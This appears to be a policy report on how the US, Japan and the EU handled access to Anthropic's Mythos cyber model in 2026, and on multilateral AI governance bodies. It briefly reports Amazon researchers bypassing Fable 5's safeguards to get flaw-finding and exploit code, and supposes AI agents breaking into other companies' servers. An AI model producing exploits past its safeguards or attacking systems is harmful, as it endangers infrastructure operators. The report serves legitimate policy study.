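Anthropic released the first version, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026 to a group of more than forty organisations called Project Glasswing. The technology site Techzine lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation among the members. Members could use the model only for defence, which in practice meant finding and fixing flaws before attackers could exploit them.

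Mythos reportedly found flaws across the major operating systems, according to CSIS. This worried governments because banks, hospitals and power companies around the world run the same few systems. Someone with a model like Mythos could find ways into them that organisations without such a model would not know about.

Britain was the first of the allies to respond. About a week after the release, its government told financial institutions to take precautions. Its AI Security Institute was one of the first bodies outside the United States to test the model.

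### Japan's defence package

Japan's Prime Minister Takaichi ordered countermeasures on 12 May, five weeks after Mythos was released. An opposition leader, Takahiro Anno, contrasted this with Britain's faster response, according to Adnkronos' *Responding to Mythos “Race Against Time”* (2026). On 14 May, the Financial Services Agency held the first meeting of a working group on the threat from Mythos. The Bank of Japan, the company that runs the Tokyo stock exchange, Japan's three largest banks and Anthropic's Japanese office took part.

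By 19 May, Japan's government had adopted a wider package, Project YATA-Shield ("Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI") (Sakamaki, 2026, *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats*). A summary from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, asks infrastructure operators and government agencies to patch flaws promptly according to risk and to prepare for incidents. The government would warn software vendors, provide technical support through Japan's AI Safety Institute, and start with finance before extending the work to other sectors.

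The package dealt with the possible victims of an attack. It placed no duty on Anthropic, and Japan had no law that would have allowed it to, so the government could only negotiate. VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI*, which relays a Kyodo report, describes talks about access to the model. Masaaki Taira, who leads the ruling party's work on cybersecurity, said in Adnkronos' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”* that the prime minister's office needed to work with the White House as well.

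By 13 May Japan's three megabanks expected to get access to Mythos, according to Toyo Keizai Online's *最新AI｢ミュトス｣のアクセス権､日本の3メガバンクが確保できる見通し* (2026). In early June Anthropic gave Japan's government access too, and the digital minister welcomed "expanded access for like-minded nations". But Japan has 15 critical infrastructure sectors, and the government had not disclosed whether any company outside finance could use the model, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*. The government may therefore have asked power and water companies to defend themselves against Mythos without access to it.

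### Europe's request

Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states also demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use every day, The Next Web reported on 1 June. No European institution could see the findings. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission in May, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice.

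On 29 May, Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco and invited it to arrange access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. On 2 June, Anthropic confirmed an expansion of Project Glasswing that included ENISA and added 150 organisations in some 15 countries (CPO Magazine). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA could use the model securely. One open question was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cites the Financial Times.

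### The export-control directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to Glasswing partners. On 12 June, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

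Anthropic now needed a licence to export, re-export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules count organisations incorporated abroad, such as a German bank, as foreign persons. They do not count lawful US residents, so a German with a green card could have kept using Fable 5. CSIS's description of the requirement as a block on people who are not US citizens is therefore slightly too broad.

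The distinction made no difference in practice, because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and shut down both models for everyone. The letter named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so its wording did not cover the older Mythos Preview.

| Date | What the Commerce Department did | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Required a licence for every foreign person | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
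| 26 June | Exempted listed organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, for Mythos 5 only | Still offline | Approved US organisations could regain access |
| 30 June | Withdrew the controls on both models | Back worldwide from 1 July | No licence needed, but wider access still under discussion |

The controls lasted 18 days. They began after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was defending itself with its own evidence, but that evidence is specific enough for the government to check. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of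 Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for official tests.

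The directive's legal basis was doubtful. The department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, which does not obviously justify a licence requirement for Canada or Japan. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew the controls.

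### How long ENISA waited

On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was five months after the April release and 100 days after Anthropic confirmed that ENISA would join Project Glasswing.

The formal US controls account for only 18 of those 100 days. They probably caused more delay than that, because Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government on access for international partners, though it no longer needed a licence. The rest of the delay seems to have come from the negotiations over secure access. Such negotiations may not need to take months, since ENISA had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had used an earlier OpenAI cyber model, which may have made the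 second arrangement easier.

The Commission also had more leverage by then. In the spring, a spokesperson had told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission would secure access to Mythos "if needed" once its powers under the AI Act began in August. Those powers might not have applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered mainly to American partners. They were easier to apply to Mythos 5, which the Commission's guidelines would probably treat as the same model as Fable 5, already on sale in Europe. The Commission has not said whether its powers influenced Anthropic.

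ENISA's access is also limited. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the agency may use the model only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1. ENISA can look for flaws in European systems, but the AI Office is responsible for judging whether Anthropic's safeguards satisfy the AI Act.

| Organisation | Access to Mythos |
|---|---|
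| First Glasswing partners, mostly American | Preview version from April |
| UK AI Security Institute | Early tests of the Preview version, but no access to 5.1 by September |
| Japan's government | Access announced in early June |
| Approved US infrastructure organisations | Mythos 5 again after 26 June |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, confirmed on 10 September, without 5.1 |

Even Britain, which was among the first to get access in April, had fallen behind by September, so access to one version evidently does not entitle an ally to the next.

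### Decisions without published criteria

Allied governments had little chance to anticipate the June directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to. In his second letter, Lutnick restored access for selected organisations but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". An operator of critical infrastructure could therefore gain or lose a defensive tool without knowing why.

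In June, the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The executive order on voluntary reviews was only weeks old, and agencies had not yet designed the process it called for.

Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features concern them, they could publish a temporary entry in the export-control list. This would show every developer what the government was worried about without requiring officials to reveal their tests.

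Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are working on a scale for rating jailbreaks, techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much ability the technique adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack takes with it, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on the third, since the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. Governments would still have to decide how to combine the scores and what total justifies taking a model off the market.

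### Whether restricting access was justified

There is a strong case for giving a model like Mythos to only a few users at first. It can help attackers as well as defenders, and each additional user adds a chance of misuse or stolen login details. A short head start lets the companies that write widely used software fix the worst flaws before similar models spread. Wide access also makes it easier to copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing with its models.

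The allies object that their banks and power grids run the same software and face the same attackers. Supporters of restriction can reply that when an American partner finds a flaw in an operating system, the vendor's patch also protects users in Frankfurt and Osaka. That is true of widely sold software, but banks also run programs written by their own staff, which nobody in Project Glasswing will check for them. Patches also take time to install, so institutions that learn of a flaw early have an advantage over those that must wait for the announcement.

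On balance, the case supports limiting access to organisations that can keep the model secure and use it for defence, but not a rule based on nationality. ENISA and the Bank of Japan are surely less likely to misuse Mythos than some of the US residents who could legally have used Fable 5 under the June letter. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction loses value once other models can do the same things. This is convincing for the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models also found, but less so for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered better at such work than any other model at the time.

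### What a shared tier would have changed

If the three governments had agreed in 2025 on a tier for models with dangerous cyber abilities, and had promised each other's testing bodies access within 30 days of a developer's first release to outside partners, ENISA and Japan's AI Safety Institute would have had Mythos Preview by 7 May. They could have settled the terms for secure access in advance, and Japan could have planned its defences with some knowledge of what the model could do. If the agreement had also covered new versions, Britain and the EU would not have had to negotiate again for Mythos 5.1.

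A shared tier could also have required a government to warn the others and give a reason before cutting off their access to a model they were testing. The June directive might still have been issued, but an exemption for allied testing bodies would have been easy to write. Lutnick's second letter included one for approved organisations.

The tier would have had to depend on more than training compute. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so any compute threshold would put them in the same tier, although Anthropic considered only one of them safe enough for general sale. A common scheme would need one test for the underlying model's capabilities and another for each version's safeguards.

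Some problems would have remained. An agreement of this kind would not stop a US administration from invoking national security, and other governments would have little recourse if it did. Europe would still have needed somewhere secure to run the model, because the Commission's own testing platform is not due until the end of 2026. A tier for models also does not settle which private companies get access. If Anthropic can safely support 200 partners and thousands of banks want to join, someone has to choose among them, and each country's finance ministry will think its own banks should come first.

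## The G7 Hiroshima Process and other multilateral bodies

The United States, Japan and the European Union dealt with Claude Mythos separately, although all three take part in several international AI bodies. Such a body could define a risk tier, assess which models belong in it, or get one country's findings accepted in another. The existing bodies do very little of this for frontier developers. Some proposals from autumn 2026 would go much further, but they lack American support.

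### The Hiroshima code of conduct

The Hiroshima AI Process began in 2023 under Japan's presidency of the G7, a group of seven large democracies in which the EU also takes part. That October, the G7 issued an international code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Its 11 actions include assessing risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards and securing model weights. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) points out that, under the code, developers should also share "evaluation reports, information on security and safety risks" and details of dangerous capabilities.

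The code is voluntary. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) noted that companies had signed up to some national commitments but not to the code, though it suggested that the code might become the basis for a global agreement. According to the UK government (2024), the G7 then asked the OECD to find a way to monitor the code's use. The OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025.

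Under this framework, an organisation answers questions in seven areas, which the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists:

1. How it identifies and evaluates risks
2. How it manages risks and protects information
3. What it discloses about its AI
4. How it governs AI and handles incidents
5. How it labels AI-generated content or makes it traceable
6. What it invests in safety research
7. How its AI serves human and global interests

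The first, second and fourth areas overlap most with the duties in frontier AI laws. The last is much broader, and organisations used it to describe projects such as diagnosing tuberculosis. The questions concern practices and policies, so a developer can explain how it tests whether its models can help with biological weapons without giving the results for any model.

In the first round, the Japanese company ABEJA's report was 10 pages long, Hitachi's 18 and Amazon's 23, according to the annex by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*.

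### Who has reported and what reviewers found

By 30 November 2026, the OECD's public list had 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from about 44 organisations, because some, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, reported in both years. Ten of the 2026 reports came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and had supplied none in 2025. These included one from RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. Mistral was among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to report, but it was not yet on the list. No Chinese company had reported.

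The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the first 20 reports. Organisations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers often published documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses mostly put the information in contracts. Several participants said that writing the report had improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams. Bogen and colleagues also concluded in their review that the process had internal and external value for companies.

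The reports are less useful for comparing companies. The OECD attributes this partly to a broad definition of advanced AI, which allowed small teams working on regional language models to report alongside frontier developers. Participants also strongly opposed ranking the reports because it could penalise honesty. This concern is fair, since a company that admits a weakness may look worse than one that keeps quiet, but a regulator has to compare developers to assign them to tiers.

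Companies that choose what to disclose may also leave out the most difficult subjects. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This is only indirect evidence about the Hiroshima reports, because the study covered many kinds of document and excluded several leading developers that were not listed.

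### Why the Hiroshima Process creates no tiers

The G7 asked organisations to apply the code in line with a risk-based approach, but it set no threshold of compute, revenue or capability at which the code's actions become more demanding. The OECD does not verify or screen participants' answers before publishing them. Companies face no penalty for not reporting or for not following the practices they report. Participants can receive public recognition under a Hiroshima brand, but the OECD states that this neither endorses their practices nor certifies that they follow the code.

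Version 2.0 of the framework, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May, comes a little closer to sorting companies because it has different questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that only use AI. However, these categories are based on roles in the supply chain, so a start-up that trains a small language model is in the same category as OpenAI. The new version was mainly meant to make reporting easier for small and medium-sized businesses. That may spread good habits, but more reports from small businesses would provide very little information about the risks from frontier models.

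The lack of compute thresholds in the code probably made it easier for the G7 to agree. In 2023 the EU was about to settle on 10^25 FLOP, the United States had just chosen 10^26, and Japan had no threshold. A common threshold would have required at least two of them to change their positions.

### Whether a Hiroshima report could satisfy a legal duty

In November 2026, Anthropic asked Japan's government to let reports submitted under the G7 Hiroshima Process count towards any legal reporting duty. How well this would work depends on what the duty requires.

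| Duty in law | What the Hiroshima framework offers | Could it satisfy the duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, as in California | A public description of how the company manages risk | Partly, if the company adds its capability thresholds and other required items |
| Report on each new frontier model | Answers about the organisation's practices | Only with a separate part for each model |
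| Give a regulator confidential evidence, as in the EU | Nothing, because the OECD publishes every answer in full | No |
| Report an incident within hours or days | A description of how the company handles incidents | No |

The OECD invites organisations to update their reports once a year. A company that reported on 1 September 2026 and discovered a serious incident on 1 December would normally update its report in September 2027, more than eight months after California's 15-day deadline.

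Confidentiality is harder to fix than timing. The OECD sensibly forbids organisations to include confidential or otherwise sensitive information in reports published on a public website. But a regulator would want some of that information, such as how an attacker got around a model's safeguards or exactly how a company protects its weights. A version required by law would therefore need a second, confidential part that goes only to regulators.

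Supporters of the framework see it as a first step. In one article, the OECD compares it to the standardised risk disclosures of large banks and describes the reports as building blocks that governments can reuse. Saeri and colleagues compare it to climate reporting, which began as inconsistent voluntary disclosure and later became compulsory in a common format. They cite a study of British listed companies, which cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors after emissions reporting became compulsory.

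Both comparisons show that voluntary reports can lead to useful law. However, banks and polluters report quantities that readers can compare across companies, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, whereas the Hiroshima reports consist mostly of descriptions. The OECD could make these reports more comparable by asking every frontier developer for a few standard facts, such as whether a model has crossed one of the company's capability thresholds and which outside evaluators have tested it.

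A government would have to specify in law that a Hiroshima report counts toward compliance with its own rules, because the OECD states that taking part is not equivalent to complying with any other framework. The reports might already have some legal force in California, where a false claim in one could break the state's rule against materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even though the OECD would not have checked it.

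### The network of AI safety institutes

Government testing institutes are better placed than the OECD to assess which models belong in a tier. In 2024, several governments formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members include the EU's AI Office and the British, American and Japanese institutes. In December 2025, after the British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their own names, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is also more accurate, because the network compares testing methods and has no authority over developers.

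Members held three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages | Seemingly minor differences in method can change the result |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B on harmful requests in ten languages | Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people had to check the automated grading |
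| July 2025 | AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Results depend on the test settings, and a score alone can hide how an agent failed |

The institutes intended the exercises to improve their methods, not to place models in legal tiers. The first exercise is still directly relevant to tiers, because two governments could adopt the same threshold and classify the same model differently.

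Suppose that Britain and Japan both put a model in the upper tier if it solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and that the model has a 20% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. If Japan's institute allows one attempt per task, it will score the model at about 20% and place it in the lower tier. If Britain's institute allows ten independent attempts per task, the expected score is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, which puts the model in the upper tier.

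The institutes can remove this kind of disagreement by agreeing on the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and how to grade the answers. They cannot decide whether the cut-off should be 50% or 80%, because that depends on how much risk a society accepts and what the upper tier requires.

The network also cannot make a developer hand over a model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* describes Farrell's analysis of how Britain and the EU responded to Mythos. Britain's AI Security Institute published tests of the model's cyber abilities within six days, but relied on Anthropic's goodwill to do so. The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office a legal basis to seek oversight of a model that a company plans to sell in Europe. Farrell recommends combining British technical skill with European legal power. The case for this was stronger by September, when Britain's institute still had no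 access to Mythos 5.1.

The OECD already runs a system for chemicals in which one country's safety tests count in another. Under its Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement, a member country must accept safety data from a laboratory in another member country if the laboratory followed OECD test guidelines and good laboratory practice. National inspectors check the laboratories. Each government still decides how to classify and regulate the chemical.

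A similar agreement for AI would let Japan use a British test of a model without adopting British law, but only if the institutes first agreed on their methods. AI is harder to cover than chemicals because a developer can update a model or its filters every few weeks, while a chemical's toxicity does not change after the test. The agreement would therefore have to specify which version the test covered and which changes would require a new test.

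### Technical standards

Standards bodies write the detailed methods that laws often refer to. National standards organisations vote on these standards, and governments do not sign or ratify them. Companies choose whether to adopt them unless a law or a customer requires it.

The best-known international standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023 by two worldwide bodies whose members include the national standards organisations of the United States, Japan and the EU countries. It specifies how an organisation should manage its AI, for instance by assigning responsibility, assessing risks and reviewing its own performance. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, and frontier developers such as Anthropic have obtained certificates.

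The certificate is portable because auditors in California and Tokyo apply the same text. But it covers the organisation's management system, so an insurance company that uses a chatbot can hold the same certificate as a company that trains frontier models. It does not show whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. A government could reasonably accept it as evidence of good internal procedures, but would need other evidence to assign a tier.

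The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have more direct legal influence, because they write the harmonised standards that can create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. Their main task under the Act has been to write standards for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and the work has been slow. The European Parliament supported postponing the high-risk rules partly to allow time for standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. Parliament adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.

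Frontier developers in the EU therefore work mainly from the Code of Practice. A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could replace much of it and would give companies more legal certainty, but it could also be outdated by the time it is published. OpenAI needed to rewrite its safety framework only 16 months after a major revision, and a standard that many countries must agree on will usually take longer than that. Standards would be most useful for things that change slowly, such as how to count training compute, what information an incident report should include and how to document a test.

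### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has produced an international treaty on AI. The EU, the United States and Britain signed it on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature, and Japan signed in February 2025. Signing a treaty does not by itself commit a country to apply it. This one takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

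The convention covers AI that may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries should adapt their measures to how severe and likely the harm is, the same idea of risk that the OECD and the AI Act use. But the convention sets no tiers or thresholds, so each country can decide what a more serious risk requires.

The treaty also has limited force over frontier developers. Its rules apply to public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the treaty's obligations directly or address the risks through other suitable measures. The treaty excludes national security and, in most cases, research and development before a system is available for use.

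The convention would probably add nothing to a country's existing laws if OpenAI's internal research model broke into another company's servers. It is more relevant to a welfare agency that uses AI to decide who receives benefits. The convention provides for regular meetings of the countries that join, which could discuss frontier models, but they would have no power under it to test a model or classify a developer.

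### The Finnish and Norwegian call for an international institution

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published the most ambitious of that year's proposals, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

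By the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission had backed the call, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported on 25 September that 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China. By 2 November the number was about 30, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). The first list included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but nobody from Japan or Britain.

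An institution with these powers could both define a tier and help to measure it, which no existing body does. It is less clear that it could get one country's finding accepted in another, because "convene" may mean only that governments would meet to discuss a model. "Explore" also does not commit anyone to creating the institution.

Three weeks before the call, OpenAI had concluded that its Astra model met the company's Critical threshold for cyberattacks. If the institution had existed and had used OpenAI's definition, it would presumably have called a meeting. But governments would first have to agree on a common definition, an independent check, a deadline for telling the institution, and what the meeting could do. A meeting held after the developer had released the model would be much less useful than one held before.

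*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a stronger institution, an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. National regulators would supervise their own developers, and the agency would certify whether each country's system met common safeguards. The agency could grow out of the network of testing institutes, starting with joint evaluations and later adding trial inspections of data centres.

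Under that plan, countries would have a strong reason to join, because those without a certified system could not import the most advanced AI chips. Countries could then accept each other's findings because the agency had approved the systems that produced them. One weakness is that the United States would have to agree to use its control over chips this way. The plan also relies on frontier training continuing to need huge numbers of advanced chips, and would be much less effective if developers found cheaper methods.

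### European support and American resistance

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Finnish and Norwegian call. Uuk, citing a Financial Times report, writes that the EU renewed its campaign for global rules after the US midterm elections in November, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Until then, it had failed to persuade President Trump. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that the EU was working through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and pointed out that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders.

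Von der Leyen sees an opportunity to discuss global AI rules with Congress but expects the process to take time. Congress could help by passing a federal law that other countries can align with, but it cannot negotiate an international agreement on the president's behalf. The election has therefore improved the EU's chances less than the change in seats might suggest.

The Trump administration has promoted a different approach through the G20, which includes the United States, Japan, the EU and China. On 2 September, ministers meeting in North Carolina adopted the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) emphasises flexible policies that promote innovation. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), governments should use existing rules for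 each sector where appropriate and add regulation only for novel issues.

The principles contain no tiers but don't rule them out. A government could argue that an AI agent that escapes a test and attacks another company is a novel issue that existing rules for banks or hospitals do not cover. The ministers also included standards for AI among their six themes, so Washington may accept technical work on testing more easily than a new institution.

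Governments have also tried looser arrangements. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that several governments, researchers and leading AI companies issued a declaration in Paris on 9 November, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Like the 2024 Seoul commitments, these are only pledges. Shared warnings could still help a country such as Japan, whose officials can demand a report only if they know about an incident.

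Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board, and the civil-society letter that called on EU leaders to strengthen enforcement of the AI Act also asked them to support the board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which publishes an annual list of the world's most important banks. That body cannot bind governments, and national authorities apply the extra capital requirements for those banks. If the Canadian board worked the same way, it could publish a list of frontier developers, and each country could set its own duties for the developers on it. That would create a common tier without a treaty, although the members would need access to enough information to draw up the list.

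### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency. The leaders' summit will take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers should disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

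The second and third guardrails could become the basis for common reports and tests, but none of the four specifies which developers it covers. Requiring independent checks would be reasonable for a handful of frontier developers but excessive if applied to every company with a chatbot, so the negotiators will need to define tiers. Britain has no statutory tier to offer as a model. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law.

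The plan's main advantage is that, unlike the Finnish and Norwegian call, a G20 agreement would include both the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. Its main difficulty is that the G20 works by consensus, so either country could block any threshold or inspection it disliked.

The technical work may therefore matter more than the Compact's wording. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. If the standards specify how to run a test and what evidence a developer should provide, the AI Office, Japan's institute and CAISI could start using them before the Manchester summit.

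## Technology councils between the US, the EU and Japan

The United States, the European Union and Japan have also worked on AI in pairs, and each pair has published joint statements or agreements on it. None of these documents changed a law on frontier developers or a test they have to pass. Pairs should be able to align risk tiers or accept each other's tests sooner than the G7 or the G20 can, because only two governments have to agree.

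### The EU-US Trade and Technology Council

President Biden and EU leaders announced the US-EU Trade and Technology Council at a summit in June 2021. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the US Trade Representative and the secretaries of state and commerce led the American side, and the commissioners for trade and competition led the European side. Ministers met six times, and officials worked in ten groups on subjects from technology standards to export controls. The council could coordinate policy and start joint projects, but its results were less durable and harder to enforce because Congress had no formal role in approving them.

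The Trade and Technology Council's main document on AI was the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), dated 1 December. It planned three expert groups, on terminology, on standards and tools, and on existing and emerging risks. The US and the EU intended to build a public collection of ways to measure AI, to track incidents and to develop compatible tests. The roadmap did not change either side's laws. The European Commission's summary of a 2023 meeting, *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023), notes that both would retain "full autonomy" and that the council would not produce standards.

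The most concrete result was a list of 65 AI terms, which the European Commission published with each side's interpretation and a shared definition. Experts issued a second edition in April 2024. The roadmap had named "risk threshold" among the terms that needed compatible definitions, but governments that share a definition can still set different thresholds. In late 2023, while the council was still meeting, the two sides chose compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

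*The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) argued that a narrow joint definition of "bias" might leave out kinds of discrimination that the EU addresses, and that legislators should define such terms themselves. The same objection would apply to a joint definition of a frontier developer, which would largely determine whom the law covers.

Ministers last met in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, and reaffirmed a risk-based approach to AI, according to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). The EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute committed to a dialogue on benchmarks, risks and future trends. The council had made more progress on some other subjects, such as common standards for charging electric lorries.

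Nobody formally abolished the council. In March 2025, PISM's *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025) predicted that the new administration would ignore it. Think tanks close to Trump considered it ineffective, and the administration wanted less regulation while the EU was bringing in the AI Act. Some Democrats had also called it inefficient, and observers had expected a review even if Kamala Harris won.

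The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, confirmed in April 2026 that Washington had little interest in reviving the council and did not want a "formal structure". *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US* (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026) reports that the two sides were discussing a looser "digital dialogue" instead. In June, *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026), citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Henna Virkkunen would be responsible for the dialogue and that it would cover the EU's digital proceedings against American companies. A dialogue about those proceedings would be a poor replacement for the council, where experts compared tests.

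### The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council

The EU and Japan still meet every year. Virkkunen co-chaired the third meeting in Tokyo on 12 May 2025 with three Japanese ministers and vice-ministers responsible for digital policy, communications and industry. She co-chaired the fourth with their successors in Brussels on 5 May 2026. The next is due in Tokyo in 2027.

At the 2025 meeting, the EU and Japan committed to signing an administrative agreement on AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU and Japan deepen AI cooperation under new digital pact*. The EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026) mentions "signing a Cooperation Arrangement" on AI research and safety, but does not make clear whether the two sides had signed it. They also promised to seek common positions at the UN and bring more governments and companies into the Hiroshima Process. On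 regulation, they only acknowledged the importance of understanding each other's systems better.

Cooperation between the EU and Japan on online platforms is more practical. The authorities that enforce the EU's Digital Services Act and Japan's equivalent law have an arrangement to work together on matters such as how platforms handle reports of illegal content. A second arrangement covers competition in digital markets. The AI Office could sign a similar arrangement with a Japanese counterpart, but Japan does not yet have binding duties on frontier developers for that counterpart to enforce. If the Diet passes the amendment to the AI Promotion Act in 2027, the Tokyo meeting would be a good time to start.

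### The US-Japan technology agreement

On 28 October 2025, Japan's science minister, Kimi Onoda, and the director of the White House's science and technology office, Michael Kratsios, signed a memorandum in Tokyo. It covers fields including AI, quantum technology, fusion and space, but does not set up a council. The *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2025) creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spend money. Either side can leave by giving written notice. If they cannot agree on an end date, the cooperation ends after 180 days.

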